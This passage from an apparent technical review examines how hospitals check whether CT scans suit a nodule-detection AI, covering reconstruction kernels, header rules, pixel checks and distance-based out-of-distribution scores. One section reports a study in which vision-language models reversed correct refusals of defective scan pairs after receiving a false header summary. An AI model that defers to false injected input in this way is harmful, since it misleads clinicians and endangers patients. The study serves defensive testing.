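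The measured diameter changed by 0.27 mm on average. For 8 of the 155 nodules (5.2%), the measurement crossed 6 mm or 8 mm, the thresholds at which the Fleischner Society's widely used guidelines change the recommended follow-up. The kernel alone could therefore change the recommendation for a patient with one of these nodules. The changes went in both directions, so neither kernel consistently led to more follow-up. In a larger set of 367 nodules from 110 patients, 12% of nodules between 6 and 10 mm crossed a threshold (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%), and none above 10 mm did.

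The average difference of 0.27 mm is small, below the 0.41 mm that Soliman gives for variation between repeat scans. In the larger set, Soliman counted a crossing only if the diameter had changed by more than 0.41 mm. The kernel therefore matters mainly for nodules already close to a threshold. Most of the nodules were solid, however, and the effect may be larger for others. Siddiki, Gallego Manzano and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a lung nodule volumetry tool for quality assurance assessment*, describe volume measurements as strongly dependent on reconstruction settings, particularly for small, faint nodules that are not fully solid.

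The detector attaches a confidence score to each nodule it marks, and these scores did not differ significantly between the kernels (p = 0.22). Soliman concludes that the kernel affects measurement but not detection. But the comparison included only nodules that the detector found in both versions. A nodule it missed with the sharp kernel would not be among the 155, so the design could hardly have revealed a loss of detection.

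Mao and colleagues, whose two patients with misread nodules appeared earlier, ran a fairer test of detection. Two radiologists first listed the most worrying nodule in each scan, 111 in all, and the researchers then checked how many a commercial program found with each kernel. It found 97 with a medium-soft kernel and 91 with a sharp one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.26). In two older studies they cite, Hwang and colleagues saw little variation in detection between three kernels in 36 screening participants, and Ebner and colleagues found no significant difference for two programs on artificial nodules in phantoms.

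The program's other outputs changed drastically, so a company that tested only detection would have wrongly concluded that the kernel made no difference. When the largest nodule the program found was the one the radiologists had chosen, it agreed with them on the nodule's type in 50 of 57 cases with the medium-soft kernel and in 11 of 62 with the sharp one. Most of the errors were solid nodules labelled calcified and so not counted as a risk. As a result, the program identified 77.5% of patients with a worrying nodule with the medium-soft kernel, but only 31.5% with the sharp one. In 58 of the 76 cases it missed with the sharp kernel, it had found the nodule but labelled it wrongly.

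The radiologists judged nodule type on images with the medium-soft kernel, which favours that kernel in the comparison but can't explain why 46 solid nodules were labelled calcified. The detection results in Mao and Soliman agree, but they are not fully independent because both detection networks were trained on the same public collection, LUNA16.

If other products behave like this one, an operating context should list conditions for each output separately. The invented detector might accept sharp kernels when it only marks nodules for a radiologist, but reject them when it also labels the nodules or recommends follow-up.

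### Simulated noise and simulated kernels

Soliman had no real pairs of scans at different doses, so the claims about noise come from simulation. Software modified about 180 scans from another public collection, LIDC-IDRI, changing one property at a time. It added random noise to imitate a lower dose, altered the balance of fine and coarse detail to imitate a different kernel, or averaged neighbouring slices to imitate thicker ones.

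Noise lowered the detector's confidence, mainly for nodules under 6 mm, but had no effect on measured diameter. The simulated kernel change altered diameter but not confidence. Soliman takes this as evidence that scan conditions have at least two separate dimensions, each linked to its own kind of failure, and argues that a monitor should report them separately instead of giving one overall quality score.

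Noise and kernel differed in their effect on confidence (p = 5.9 × 10⁻³²). A p-value that small makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't mean the effect is large. Outright misses remained rare, and Soliman describes the fall in confidence as an early warning but doesn't claim that it shows more missed nodules.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Soliman, 2026), published in March, reports a pilot with the same detector on 21 scans containing 126 nodules that at least three radiologists had marked. The detector found 57 nodules on the original scans, 53 at a simulated half dose, 52 at a quarter dose, and only 33 at a simulated slice thickness of 5 mm. Soliman therefore identified slice thickness as the main threat to detection, whereas the June preprint emphasises noise and gives no results for slice thickness. The two don't strictly contradict each other, since noise can lower confidence without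 causing many misses, but a hospital that read only the June preprint might overlook slice thickness.

Other results on slice thickness are consistent with the pilot. Mao and colleagues found no significant difference between 1 mm and 2 mm slices, and the commercial detector described earlier found fewer nodules on 5 mm slices than on 1 mm slices. Performance probably starts to drop somewhere above 2 mm, so the invented detector's limit of 2.5 mm is a reasonable place to start testing.

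In both simulation studies, the detector had probably trained on many of the scans that Soliman later degraded, because its training collection, LUNA16, is a selection of 888 scans from LIDC-IDRI. Networks tend to be unusually confident on scans they trained on, and added noise may remove some of that advantage, which would exaggerate the drop. The detector also found only 45% of the nodules on the unaltered scans in the pilot, which is oddly low, possibly because of a fault in how the scans were prepared or a strict confidence cut-off.

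The simulated kernel did not match the real one either. It changed diameters by about 1 mm, nearly four times the change in the real pairs. But the real change of kernel altered the measure of fine detail about eight times as much as the simulated one did, and raised fine-grained noise about fivefold. Soliman reports this mismatch and argues that the pattern of effects carries over to real scans even though their sizes don't.

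That argument is weakest where the preprint most relies on it, for the claim that changing the kernel doesn't affect detection. A real sharp kernel amplifies noise, and the simulations suggest that noise is what lowers confidence. If the simulated kernel added too little noise, it would appear not to affect detection even if a real kernel does. The real pairs can't settle the matter because they left out any nodule that disappeared. The results from Mao and colleagues support the claim better, though they come from a different program and leave room for a modest loss.

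Simulating dose has a similar weakness. Soliman added noise to the finished image, but in a real low-dose scan the noise enters the raw measurements and the kernel then shapes its texture. The harmonization study described earlier added noise to the raw measurements, which is more realistic. With a phantom, the dose can actually be changed, because repeated scans harm nobody. In *Application of a pulmonary nodule detection program using AI technology*, researchers scanned a chest phantom with artificial nodules at tube currents from 160 down to 10 milliamperes, three times at each setting. The repeats show how much a detector's output varies between scans at the same setting. *Performance Evaluation of Four Deep Learning-Based CAD Systems and Manual Reading* used the same make of phantom, with 28 artificial nodules, to compare four detection systems, whereas Soliman relied on one. The size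 and position of every artificial nodule are known exactly, but a plastic chest has no disease and far less variety than real patients.

### Recognising a kernel from the pixels

The most useful part of Soliman's preprint for a runtime check is a fingerprint of four numbers that software calculates from small patches of tissue. The numbers measure noise, edge sharpness, the ratio of fine to coarse detail, and how closely neighbouring pixels resemble each other. Calculating them doesn't require access to the network being protected.

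On real patient scans, the fingerprint separated soft from sharp reconstructions with an AUC of about 0.95. Soliman also tested it on phantom scans made with different strengths of iterative reconstruction, a method that reduces noise by refining the image repeatedly. The AUC for distinguishing these from conventional reconstructions was 0.91 at the 30% setting, 0.98 at 50% and about 0.99 at 70%, so smaller changes were harder to recognise. The soft and sharp kernels used for the patient scans, B30f and B80f, are far apart, so 0.95 may overstate how well the fingerprint would perform on a hospital's scans, which will include kernels between them. Telling two known reconstructions apart is also easier than recognising that a scan differs from everything in the development data.

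The paired patient scans used kernels with different names, B30f and B80f, which Soliman describes as "soft/STANDARD" and "sharp/LUNG". The header's kernel field could therefore distinguish them if the scanner had filled it in correctly, although the preprint's title describes these effects as "invisible to DICOM metadata" and its abstract calls the field uninformative. With the field filled in correctly, a header check that permitted only B30f would have stopped every B80f scan. All eight nodules that crossed a size threshold came from pairs that this check could separate.

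The identical labels belong to the phantom scans, where the kernel field contained STANDARD whether or not the scanner had used iterative reconstruction. The Cancer Imaging Archive, which hosts the scans, describes an abdominal phantom with artificial lesions in a liver insert, and the iterative reconstructions all come from one GE scanner. The label was correct, because only the strength of the iterative reconstruction changed and the kernel field isn't meant to record that. Soliman compared the fingerprint with that one field, so another field might have shown the difference.

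The phantom also doesn't show that the hidden difference affects a nodule detector, because it has no lungs and Soliman reports no detector results on it. The preprint therefore shows a change in the AI's output only where the header could have given a warning, and Soliman did not measure the output where the header failed. Testing whether a difference the header misses changes the AI's output would take a paired experiment on chest scans with identical kernel labels and different iterative settings. The result could well support Soliman, since noise reduction does alter texture, but this preprint is not a reason to drop header checks on kernels.

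### Whether manufacturers differ

A hospital that uses several makes of scanner wants to know whether each needs a separate check. Soliman collected soft and sharp reconstructions of 737 matched nodules from GE, Philips, Siemens and Toshiba scanners and recorded the detector's internal activations on each reconstruction. Subtracting the soft version's activations from the sharp version's removes the effect of the anatomy and leaves the effect of the reconstruction kernel.

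The average effect pointed in nearly the same direction for all four manufacturers. The cosine similarity between their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.91 to 0.96 across the network's layers. Soliman then trained a simple classifier on scans from three manufacturers to separate soft from sharp reconstructions, and tested it on scans from the fourth. Its AUC was between 0.94 and 0.98, about the same as for classifiers trained and tested on a single manufacturer. Toshiba scans gave the lowest result, 0.90, and Siemens scans the highest, 1.00.

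Soliman suggests that a description of acceptable scans made with one group of scanners could be partly reused for another. He calls the result preliminary because it concerns values inside one detector and he has not yet repeated it with the four-number fingerprint. Cosine similarity also ignores the size of a change. If a sharp GE kernel shifts the numbers twice as far as a sharp Philips kernel, a threshold set on GE scans will miss some of the sharp Philips scans even though the directions match.

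Studies of pathology slides found something similar. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) used tissue samples from 46 organs, prepared with 13 staining conditions and digitised on seven scanners. Changing the scanner appeared to shift the output of large pathology networks by a nearly constant amount, but closer analysis showed that correcting the effect required retraining deep layers of the network, not just subtracting the shift. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) trained networks to give matching results when different scanners digitised the same slide. Training with three types of scanner improved agreement across all six by 27%, and more types helped further, but two similar models from Leica added little. Developers choosing scanners for their development data therefore seem to gain more from variety than from the number of scanner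 models.

CT scanners from different manufacturers also differ in ways unrelated to the kernel. *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization* (2025) contains scans of one phantom from many machines, and scans from the same manufacturer resemble each other more than those from different manufacturers. Testing a network on a new Siemens model can therefore give too favorable a result if the network was trained on other Siemens models. Before comparing kernels, Soliman subtracted each manufacturer's average, including that of the manufacturer held back for testing. A hospital buying its first scanner from a given manufacturer has no such average, so it would have to collect some scans before a check built this way could work on that machine.

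## Checks on the scanner metadata

A header check can work on a new scanner from the first day because it doesn't need earlier scans from that machine. The company with the hypothetical nodule detector already has its list of tested conditions, but it still has to make several decisions before software can check a real header against that list.

### Turning the list into rules

Modality (the type of scan), body part, manufacturer, kernel, slice thickness and patient age come directly from the list. The company should also check the scanner model and its software version. It tested two models from A and one from B, and other models from the same makers may produce different images. A software update can change how a scanner reconstructs images without changing the names of the settings. But if the company lists approved software versions, every scan from an updated machine will fail the check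 until somebody approves the new version. The company might therefore let an unlisted version through with a warning and refuse only an unlisted manufacturer or model.

Header text also has to be standardized before software can compare it. Two scanners from one maker may give its name as "A MEDICAL SYSTEMS" and "A Healthcare", and a chest scan may be labeled "CHEST", "Chest" or "THORAX". A table of accepted spellings, checked by a person, solves this. Accepting any close spelling is risky, because the soft and sharp Siemens kernels compared earlier, B30f and B80f, differ by one character. DICOM stores an age as three digits and a letter for the unit, so "018M" means eighteen months. If software drops the letter and checks only that the number is at least 18, it will treat this child as an adult.

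The kernel rule has to list kernel names separately for each manufacturer. Ideally the company would list every combination of scanner model, kernel and slice thickness it tested, so that untested combinations fail the check too.

Each field needs its own rule for missing values. Rejecting every scan with a missing kernel would exclude many suitable scans, because the field is optional, but accepting them all would give no protection on machines that never record it. Software can sometimes fill the gap by calculating age from the dates of birth and scan, or by estimating the body part from the pixels. Genereaux and colleagues raise the possibility of marking some inputs as optional, so that an application can run without them. That is sensible for an input that only improves the result, but not for the kernel, which can change a nodule's label from solid to calcified.

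A chest examination usually contains several series, or separate sets of images. There may be thin slices with a soft kernel, the same slices with a sharp kernel, thicker slices for quick reading, and views from the front and side. The check should test each series and send one that fits to the detector. If more than one fits, the rules need a fixed order of preference, such as thinnest permitted slices first. Otherwise, the detector's answer may depend on which series arrived first. Much of a header check's work is therefore choosing the right series, and it needs to refuse an examination only when no series fits.

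Genereaux and colleagues do not settle how tolerant this choice should be. They give the example of an application for scans labelled "brain" that receives one labelled "head", which contains the brain. The same problem arises when the nodule detector receives a whole-body CT. A strict rule would exclude the scan even though it includes good images of the lungs, while a tolerant one would let the detector search the abdomen and pelvis as well.

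Finally, the software should log the values it found, the version of the rules, the series it chose and the reason for any rejection. Genereaux and colleagues recommend tracking what share of studies an application rejects and why. Without the reasons, a hospital can't tell whether its rules are rejecting unsuitable scans or suitable ones whose metadata contains a new spelling.

### Three scans

The table shows the company's final rules and the header values of three scans after the software has tidied the spellings and picked the best available series.

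| Field | Permitted values | Woman, 64 | Man, 58 | Man, 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modality | CT | CT | CT | CT |
| Body part | CHEST | CHEST | CHEST | CHEST (false) |
| Manufacturer and model | A1, A2, B1 | A1 | B1 | A2 |
| Software version | 4.1 or 4.2 on A; 7.0 on B | 4.2 | 7.0 | 4.1 |
| Kernel | S20 on A; Smooth on B | S20 | Smooth | S20 |
| Slice thickness | up to 2.5 mm | 1.0 mm | 5.0 mm | 1.0 mm |
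| Age | 18 years or over | 064Y | 058Y | 041Y |
| Result | | pass | fail | pass |

One of the five series in the woman's examination met every condition. The scanner had sent only 5 mm slices from the 58-year-old man's scan to the archive, so the check rejected it and logged the slice thickness as the reason.

A 41-year-old man with abdominal pain was due for a scan. The technician selected the chest protocol by mistake, so the scanner recorded the body part as chest, although the images run from the base of the lungs to the pelvis. The metadata check passed the scan, and the nodule detector marked nothing in the few centimetres of lung it received. The hospital's records now contain a chest result with no nodules, which a doctor next year may take for a clear scan of the whole chest. The check's rules were correct and the software applied them correctly, so testing it on made-up headers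 would not have revealed the problem.

### How deployment software expresses the rules

Hospitals can build this software on MONAI Deploy, a free set of tools for packaging and running medical AI systems. In *Current State of Community-Driven Radiological AI Deployment in Medical Imaging*, Gupta, Erdal and colleagues describe how it can receive scans, manage the AI system's runs and forward the results.

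The documentation from MONAI describes rules for selecting series in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. Each selection has a name and a list of conditions on DICOM fields. For the nodule detector, the beginning of a rule might be:

```
"name": "Chest CT",
"conditions": {
  "Modality": "CT",
  "BodyPartExamined": "(?i)^(chest|thorax)$"
}
```

A condition normally requires an exact match. Text fields can also use a pattern, as in the last condition. There, "(?i)" makes the match ignore capitalization, and "^" and "$" mark the start and end of the text. Without those two symbols, the pattern would also match a longer label that contains the word "chest". Numerical fields can have an upper limit, a lower limit or a range, which covers the rule on slice thickness. Another test checks image orientation and can exclude front and side views.

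An older version of MONAI's grammar lists exact matches, text patterns and sets of values but no numerical ranges, so a hospital running it may need extra code to enforce "at most 2.5 mm". Both versions restrict conditions to the fields that the software defines as properties of a study or series, so a hospital would have to confirm that the kernel is one of those fields before relying on a kernel rule.

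Patterns can also fail unnoticed. One of MONAI's examples puts a condition on the series description, but the second half of its pattern matches any text, so the condition excludes nothing. This is harmless in an example, but in a hospital's rules such a condition would look like a restriction and never reject a scan.

Commercial products contain similar rules. According to Siemens Healthineers' *Data Selection Rules*, each application in the AI-Rad Companion family has its own JSON file of rules and runs only on data that match them. The rules can require that a field is present or has a certain value, and they can combine these tests with AND and OR to list permitted combinations. They can also test private fields, which manufacturers define outside the DICOM standard. The prostate MRI product whose public documents omitted the required field strength belongs to this family, so the limit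 may well be in a rule file that people comparing products don't see.

### How often the header is wrong

Real headers also contain false values like the one in the abdominal scan. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) describes software for cleaning up research collections of chest X-rays, a task that required knowing whether each image was a frontal or a lateral (side) view. The series description gave the view for only 12,580 of 22,274 images (56.5%), and relying on it would have meant labelling a lateral view as frontal in 364 of those (2.9%).

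Suppose a product that accepts only frontal views relied on this field. If the check rejected images with no recorded view, it would refuse 9,694 of these images (43.5%), regardless of their actual view. If it accepted them, it would not screen those images at all. Either way, it would accept the 364 lateral views labeled as frontal. Missing values are therefore a much bigger practical problem for this field than false ones, although a false value is more dangerous on any one scan because nothing in the header looks unusual.

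The numbers won't apply directly to a particular hospital. Selby and colleagues used data from 39 centres in seven countries, mostly gathered for research during the COVID-19 pandemic, and a single hospital may be far more consistent than the combined data. The figures are also for the series description, which is free text, and don't cover DICOM's separate field for the view. Fields that a scanner fills in automatically, such as manufacturer and slice thickness, are probably more reliable than those that depend on a person's choice of protocol.

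### Software that standardises the labels

A hospital can also install software that cleans up header labels before any other program uses them. *Evaluation of standardized DICOM labels assigned by a hybrid AI tool* (Tariq, Vernooij and colleagues, 2026) studied one commercial tool at a company that reads scans remotely for about 40 NHS trusts in the UK. The tool first applies rules to the existing header. Where the header is incomplete, it can use a neural network to identify details such as the body part from the pixels.

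A senior trainee radiologist reviewed the tool's labels on 422 X-ray images and 1,503 CT series. On chest X-rays, every label was right. On chest CT, the body part was right for 230 of the 243 series that had a label (94.7%). The tool always identified whether the patient had received contrast dye, but it correctly identified the phase (how long after the injection the scan took place) in only 142 of 171 series (83%). It was less accurate on whole-body scans, where it labelled the body part correctly in 33 of 40 examinations.

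Another 56 chest CT series had no body-part label. Tariq and colleagues left these out of the accuracy figure because they think the labels probably disappeared when the company anonymised the data for the study. If the tool failed to label them, it labelled 230 of 299 series correctly (77%). The review may also have been generous, because the radiologist could see each label while judging it, and it is easier to agree with a plausible label than to produce the same one independently.

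The study doesn't report how accurate the original labels were, so it can't show how many errors the tool removed. It also didn't test labels for the manufacturer, kernel or slice thickness. The nodule detector would benefit mainly from a more consistent body-part field. If the hospital uses such a tool, it should keep the original value in the log, because a wrong standardised label looks as tidy as a correct one.

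### Comparing the header with the pixels

Software that checked the anatomy would easily catch the abdominal scan with the chest label. In *Body Part Regression for CT Images*, Schuhegger (2021) trained a network that takes one CT slice and returns a single score for its height in the body. The network is trained on slices from the same scan, whose order is known, and learns to give higher scores to slices nearer the head. Nobody has to label the body parts, so she could train it on more than 2,000 scans.

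The scores of the lowest and highest slices show which part of the body a scan covers. The scans used to train one lung cancer network typically ran from about 40 to 75 on Schuhegger's scale, and those for a liver network from about 0 to 56. If the 41-year-old's scan ran from 5 to 45, software could detect that most of his lungs were missing, whatever the header contained.

Schuhegger compared her network's results with the body-part field in the file headers of three public collections. In one collection, all 404 CT scans were labeled KIDNEY, although many showed much more than the kidneys and at least one showed mainly the chest. Another file contained two scans stuck together, one of them upside down. She chose these as examples and did not measure how often the header or the network was wrong, so they don't show how reliable such a check is.

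She did measure the effect of using the scores to limit which parts of a scan other networks analysed. Eight networks for outlining organs or tumours ran on 60 scans, many of which included body regions that the networks had rarely or never seen in training. In 177 cases, a network marked something on slices that didn't contain its target. Removing everything outside the range of the network's training scans caught 164 of these cases (93%). A network for structures in the head accounted for 60 of the 177 cases, all of which were caught, and without it the figure is 104 of 117 (89%). The same step cut off part of a correct outline in 13 cases. It could be useful for the nodule detector, because the hospital could accept whole-body scans and analyse only the chest.

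The scores can also show whether the slices are in the right order and whether the header gives the correct spacing between them. The network detected all 50 scans that Schuhegger had turned upside down. It was less sensitive to spacing errors, and flagged more than half of the altered scans only when the stated spacing was more than about 40% too large or 25% too small. It would probably detect a header that gave 2.5 mm for slices 5 mm apart, but would often miss one that gave 2.0 mm for slices 2.5 mm apart.

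A pixel check is independent of the header only if it doesn't use the same information. Selby and colleagues found that a network trained to recognise frontal chest X-rays got worse when they removed the text printed on the images, because it had partly learned to use the printed labels. If a technician's mistake affected both the printed label and the header, such a check could agree with the header and both be wrong.

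### MR-CLIP and deliberately damaged headers

Body part is fairly easy to recognise. Avci, Borges and colleagues (2026) went further in *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* and asked whether a brain MRI looks as it should, given all the settings in its header. The timing of the radio pulses largely determines which tissues appear bright, so a false echo time or repetition time (two of the main timings) in the header should be detectable from the image.

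MR-CLIP, a system by Avci and colleagues, turns the scan's header into a sentence that lists the scanner, the type of pulse sequence and the timings. One network converts the sentence into a feature vector, and another does the same for the scan. Training brings the two vectors close together when the settings match and pushes them apart when they don't. After training, the cosine similarity between the vectors serves as a score for how well the scan fits its header. Avci and colleagues had 169,634 scans from 40,005 patients at two London hospital trusts. They merged the 21,660 combinations of settings in these scans into 1,415 groups so that trivial differences in timing wouldn't count as mismatches.

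To test the system, Avci and colleagues damaged the headers of scans it had not trained on. They changed the timings, from small shifts up to confusing seconds with milliseconds. They also replaced descriptions, sequence names and scanner names with wrong ones, or deleted them. With half of the headers damaged, the similarity score separated damaged from intact headers with an AUC of 0.997 for the most severe deletions, 0.981 for the most severe wrong labels and 0.976 for confused units. The AUC was at least 0.909 even for small shifts in timing. Wrong or missing series descriptions were hard to detect because the researchers had deliberately left that unreliable field out when they formed the groups.

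The highest of these figures is the least useful. A header check can detect an empty field without a neural network, and a simple range rule would catch an echo time that is a thousand times too small. MR-CLIP adds most when a header is complete and plausible but false, so the result for wrong labels matters most. However, the severe errors in that test changed several fields at once, while a technician's mistake might change only one.

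There are other reasons to expect worse performance in a hospital. Avci and colleagues invented the errors, and real mistakes may be subtler. They report that the AUC rose with the share of damaged headers, but an AUC shouldn't depend on that share. Unless there is a good explanation, the figures for data with half the headers damaged are an uncertain guide to a hospital where one header in a hundred is wrong. They don't give a false alarm rate for any threshold. In a sample of 30 patients, the similarity between real scans and their own settings averaged 0.37 with a standard deviation of 0.17, so scores vary a lot even when the header is right. All the training scans were brain MRIs, and Avci and colleagues describe their evidence as strongest for adults. The company deepc partly funded the work and employs one of the authors.

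MR-CLIP also can't replace the header check. A correctly labeled scan with a sharp kernel matches its header but is still outside the nodule detector's operating context. A good match only makes it safer to apply the written rules to that header.

### When a language model sees both

Vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in words, may be an unreliable way to compare a scan with its header. *Same Evidence, Different Verdicts* (Avelar, 2026) tested nine such models on a simple task and found that the answer could depend on when the header arrived.

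Avelar took 60 pairs of chest CT series from the National Lung Screening Trial. Both series in a pair came from the same examination and covered the same part of the chest. He made defective versions by cutting slices off one end of a series, removing a block from the middle, or shifting the two series so that they covered different parts. With the originals, this gave 240 cases in which the slice positions showed exactly what, if anything, was missing. Each model received a picture of the pair and had to admit or refuse it. In some runs it also received a one-line header summary that falsely described a defective pair as complete.

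Four of the models distinguished defective pairs from good ones well enough for the main comparison. Avelar counted how many of the defects that a model had correctly refused from the image alone it then admitted when given the false summary. With the two series lined up side by side, Claude Haiku 5.5 admitted 2% when the summary came with the image, but 91% when it came after the model's own refusal. The figures were 43% and 100% for Nemotron-3.5-VL, and 0% and 21% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. In the reverse order, with the false summary first and the image second, the two Claude models corrected 98% to 100% of the errors that the summary had caused.

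When Avelar only asked the models to confirm their decision, they reversed none of 1,072 correct refusals, so being asked a second time doesn't explain the reversals. Claiming that the pair was complete, without giving any header values, changed few of the Claude models' answers but 30% to 44% of Nemotron's. The false summary still reversed 52% to 99% of refusals when it was presented as the output of a software tool, which is how an automated system would probably deliver it.

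Adding one sentence that told the model the header might be wrong and to trust the image reduced the reversals after a refusal to 9% or less. But when the false summary described a good pair as cut short, Haiku followed the summary in about 95% of cases despite the warning.

The defects were artificial, and each model received only one cross-section per series. But Haiku also at first refused 23 of 24 unedited pairs whose coverage really differed. As before, it admitted most of them, 21 of the 23, when the false summary came afterwards, and only 5 when the summary came with the image. Avelar didn't test any GPT or Gemini models.

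A hospital does not need a language model for this task. A fixed rule that compared the extent and brightness of the two series missed 1 of 360 artificial defect views and none of 48 real ones. Haiku, given only the side-by-side image, refused 55% of the good pairs. Avelar chose the task because the right answer is certain, and the results are mainly a warning about harder checks that have no simple rule. He recommends testing a model with contradictory headers, delivered in the order the real system uses, and withholding the header from any model that fails. A hospital can avoid the problem by running the header check and the pixel check separately and refusing the scan if either fails.

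### Changes that leave the header correct

A header check needs almost no computing power. By comparison, Schuhegger's body-part network took about five seconds per scan on an ordinary processor, and the X-ray pipeline from Selby and colleagues took about 17 seconds per image with 100 processors and a graphics card. It makes sense to run the header check first because it can remove scans of knees or children, scans from unlisted scanners, and scans with thick slices before the slower checks start.

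A metadata check can miss some changes to an image even when every field is accurate. For example, a rule on the kernel label would miss the iterative reconstruction in Soliman's phantom scans. A rule on a private field, which the Siemens grammar can test, might reveal such a change, but someone would have to know that the setting matters and where that manufacturer records it.

Suppose the hospital installs noise-reduction software between its scanners and its archive. The software smooths every image and copies the original header onto the result. DICOM lets software mark an image as derived from another, and a rule can detect that mark. If the software doesn't add it, the manufacturer, model, kernel, slice thickness and age are all still correct, so every scan passes as before. An audit would find no errors in those fields, and a tool that standardises labels would have nothing to correct,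 but the detector is now processing images with a texture that the company never tested.

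## How a scan is compared with the training and test data

Those smoothed scans differ from the ones the company tested only in their pixels, so catching them takes a comparison check. Nearly all such checks work the same way. The maker computes a feature vector for each development scan and summarises the vectors, for example by their average. When a new scan arrives, software computes its feature vector in the same way and scores how far it lies from the development vectors. The scan fails if its score is above a threshold, which the maker sets using suitable scans kept out of the earlier steps.

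### Choosing what to measure

*Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)* (Konz, Osuala and colleagues, 2024) uses 464 direct measurements of each image, known as radiomic features. Some describe overall brightness and others texture, such as how often two particular shades of grey occur side by side. The software repeats the measurements on filtered copies of the image that contain mainly coarse or mainly fine detail. Soliman's fingerprint, described earlier, consists of four measurements of the same kind.

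Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, instead took their features from inside networks that read chest X-rays. Each layer produces a set of maps, one for each pattern it responds to, and averaging each map gives one number. These numbers can come from any layer, but the best layer depended on what was unusual about the image. Grey squares and white rings added to the X-rays were easiest to detect at different depths. For real pacemakers, the last hidden layer, a common choice, gave an AUC of 0.57, while the best layer gave 0.75.

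Anthony and Kamnitsas could identify the best layer only because they had X-rays with pacemakers to test. They suggest running separate detectors at several depths and flagging an image if any detector flags it. This should catch more kinds of unusual image, but four detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of suitable scans could together wrongly flag up to 4%.

The choice of features can decide whether a check works. Konz and colleagues used breast MRI slices from GE scanners as the familiar data and tried to detect slices from Siemens scanners. With radiomic features, the AUC was 1.00. With features from a network trained on everyday photographs it was 0.43, and with features from one trained on radiology images it was 0.35. An AUC below 0.5 means the Siemens slices mostly lay closer to the average GE slice than other GE slices did. For brain MRI with a different pulse sequence, however, features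 from the photograph network did better than radiomic features, with an AUC of 0.91 against 0.76.

Radiomic features vary with disease as well as with the scanner. In another test, Konz and colleagues measured each breast image's distance from a set of healthy ones. Unhealthy breasts tended to be farther away, and the distance distinguished them from healthy ones with an AUC of 0.95. A check built this way on mostly healthy development data would tend to reject scans from the patients who most need a diagnosis. The company with the nodule detector could reduce that risk by measuring noise and sharpness only in small patches of normal tissue.

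### Mahalanobis distance

The simplest score is the straight-line distance from the new scan's vector to the average vector, which Konz and colleagues use for single images. It ignores the fact that some features rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give its square as:

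D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the new scan's feature vector and μ is the average feature vector of the development scans. Σ is the covariance matrix of the development scans' features, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives more weight to differences from the average in directions where the development scans vary little.

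Suppose the nodule detector's check uses only noise and sharpness. Sharp kernels increase both, so the two have a correlation of 0.6 in the development data. If a and b are the numbers of standard deviations by which a scan's noise and sharpness differ from their means, the formula becomes:

D² = (a² − 2 × 0.6 × ab + b²) / (1 − 0.6²)

A new scan has noise 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and sharpness 1.5 below it. Neither value is unusual alone, since about 13% of normally distributed values lie at least that far from their mean. But together they give a D² of (2.25 + 2.70 + 2.25) / 0.64, or 11.25. If the two features are jointly normally distributed, 99% of suitable scans have a D² below 9.21, so this scan fails. It is both grainy and blurred, perhaps because staff combined a very low dose with a smooth kernel. A scan that is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on both features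 has a D² of only 2.81, although its straight-line distance from the mean is the same.

The same property lets some altered scans pass. The hospital's noise-reduction software removes grain and also blurs the image, and suitable scans already differ from one another in this way. An average scan that lost 1.5 standard deviations of both noise and sharpness would score 2.81 and pass. Losing 3 standard deviations of both would raise the score to 11.25.

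The Mahalanobis distance works best if the development scans form a single oval cloud that is densest at the average. Scans from two manufacturers may form two clouds, with the average in the gap between them. A scan unlike either manufacturer's could then get a low score because it lies near the average. Anthony and Kamnitsas calculate a separate average for each disease class and use the smallest distance. A maker could do the same for each permitted combination of scanner and kernel.

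There must also be enough scans to estimate Σ. Woodland and colleagues tried the method on networks that outline the liver. For one MRI network, trained on 337 scans, inverting Σ took about 2.6 hours and the result filled 75.5 gigabytes, a size that implies roughly 100,000 features. With so many more features than scans, the training scans don't vary at all in many directions, and the formula gives enormous weight to any departure in those directions. This probably explains why the average distance was about 1,200 for the training scans but about 1.5 billion for the test scans, whether or not the network had outlined the liver well.

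Woodland and colleagues raised the AUC from 0.48 to 0.93 by first applying principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the training scans vary most and keeps only some of them. They were trying to detect scans that the network outlined badly, not scans from a different source, and this test had only 27 scans. They also chose the number of directions by comparing results on those same scans, so 0.93 is probably too high, but the size of the improvement shows how badly excess features can affect the score.

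PCA can also discard the evidence that a scan is unusual. In the two-feature example, noise and sharpness mostly rise and fall together, so PCA with one component would keep only that shared direction. The grainy, blurred scan is exactly average in that direction because +1.5 and −1.5 cancel out, so its distance would be 0 and it would pass the check.

### Nearest-neighbour distance

Another score is the new scan's distance to nearby development scans, whose feature vectors don't need to form any particular shape. Woodland and colleagues calculate it as ‖f(x) − f(zₖ)‖, the straight-line distance from the new scan's feature vector to the kth nearest training vector. If two manufacturers' scans form separate clusters, a scan in the gap is far from both and gets a high score.

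The distance to a scan's nearest neighbours can also be used to detect the odd combination in the two-feature example, without estimating the correlation. If the features are normally distributed, suitable scans are about 68 times as dense around the scan that is high on both features as around the grainy, blurred one, so the grainy scan's nearest neighbours are roughly eight times as far away.

On the raw features from the same liver network, this score had an AUC of 0.87, against 0.48 for the Mahalanobis distance. But it relies on straight-line distance being meaningful. A feature whose values span a large range will dominate the distance unless the maker rescales it, and with very many features, all distances tend to become similar.

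The result also depends on k. If k is 1, one bad scan in the development data, such as one with the wrong kernel, is enough to let similar scans pass. Woodland and colleagues got their best results for this network with a k of 256, although there were only 337 training scans. At that setting, the score is closer to a distance from the middle of the collection than to a distance from neighbours. If 30 of the 337 scans had come from one scanner, a new scan's resemblance to those 30 would have little effect on its score.

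### Reconstruction error

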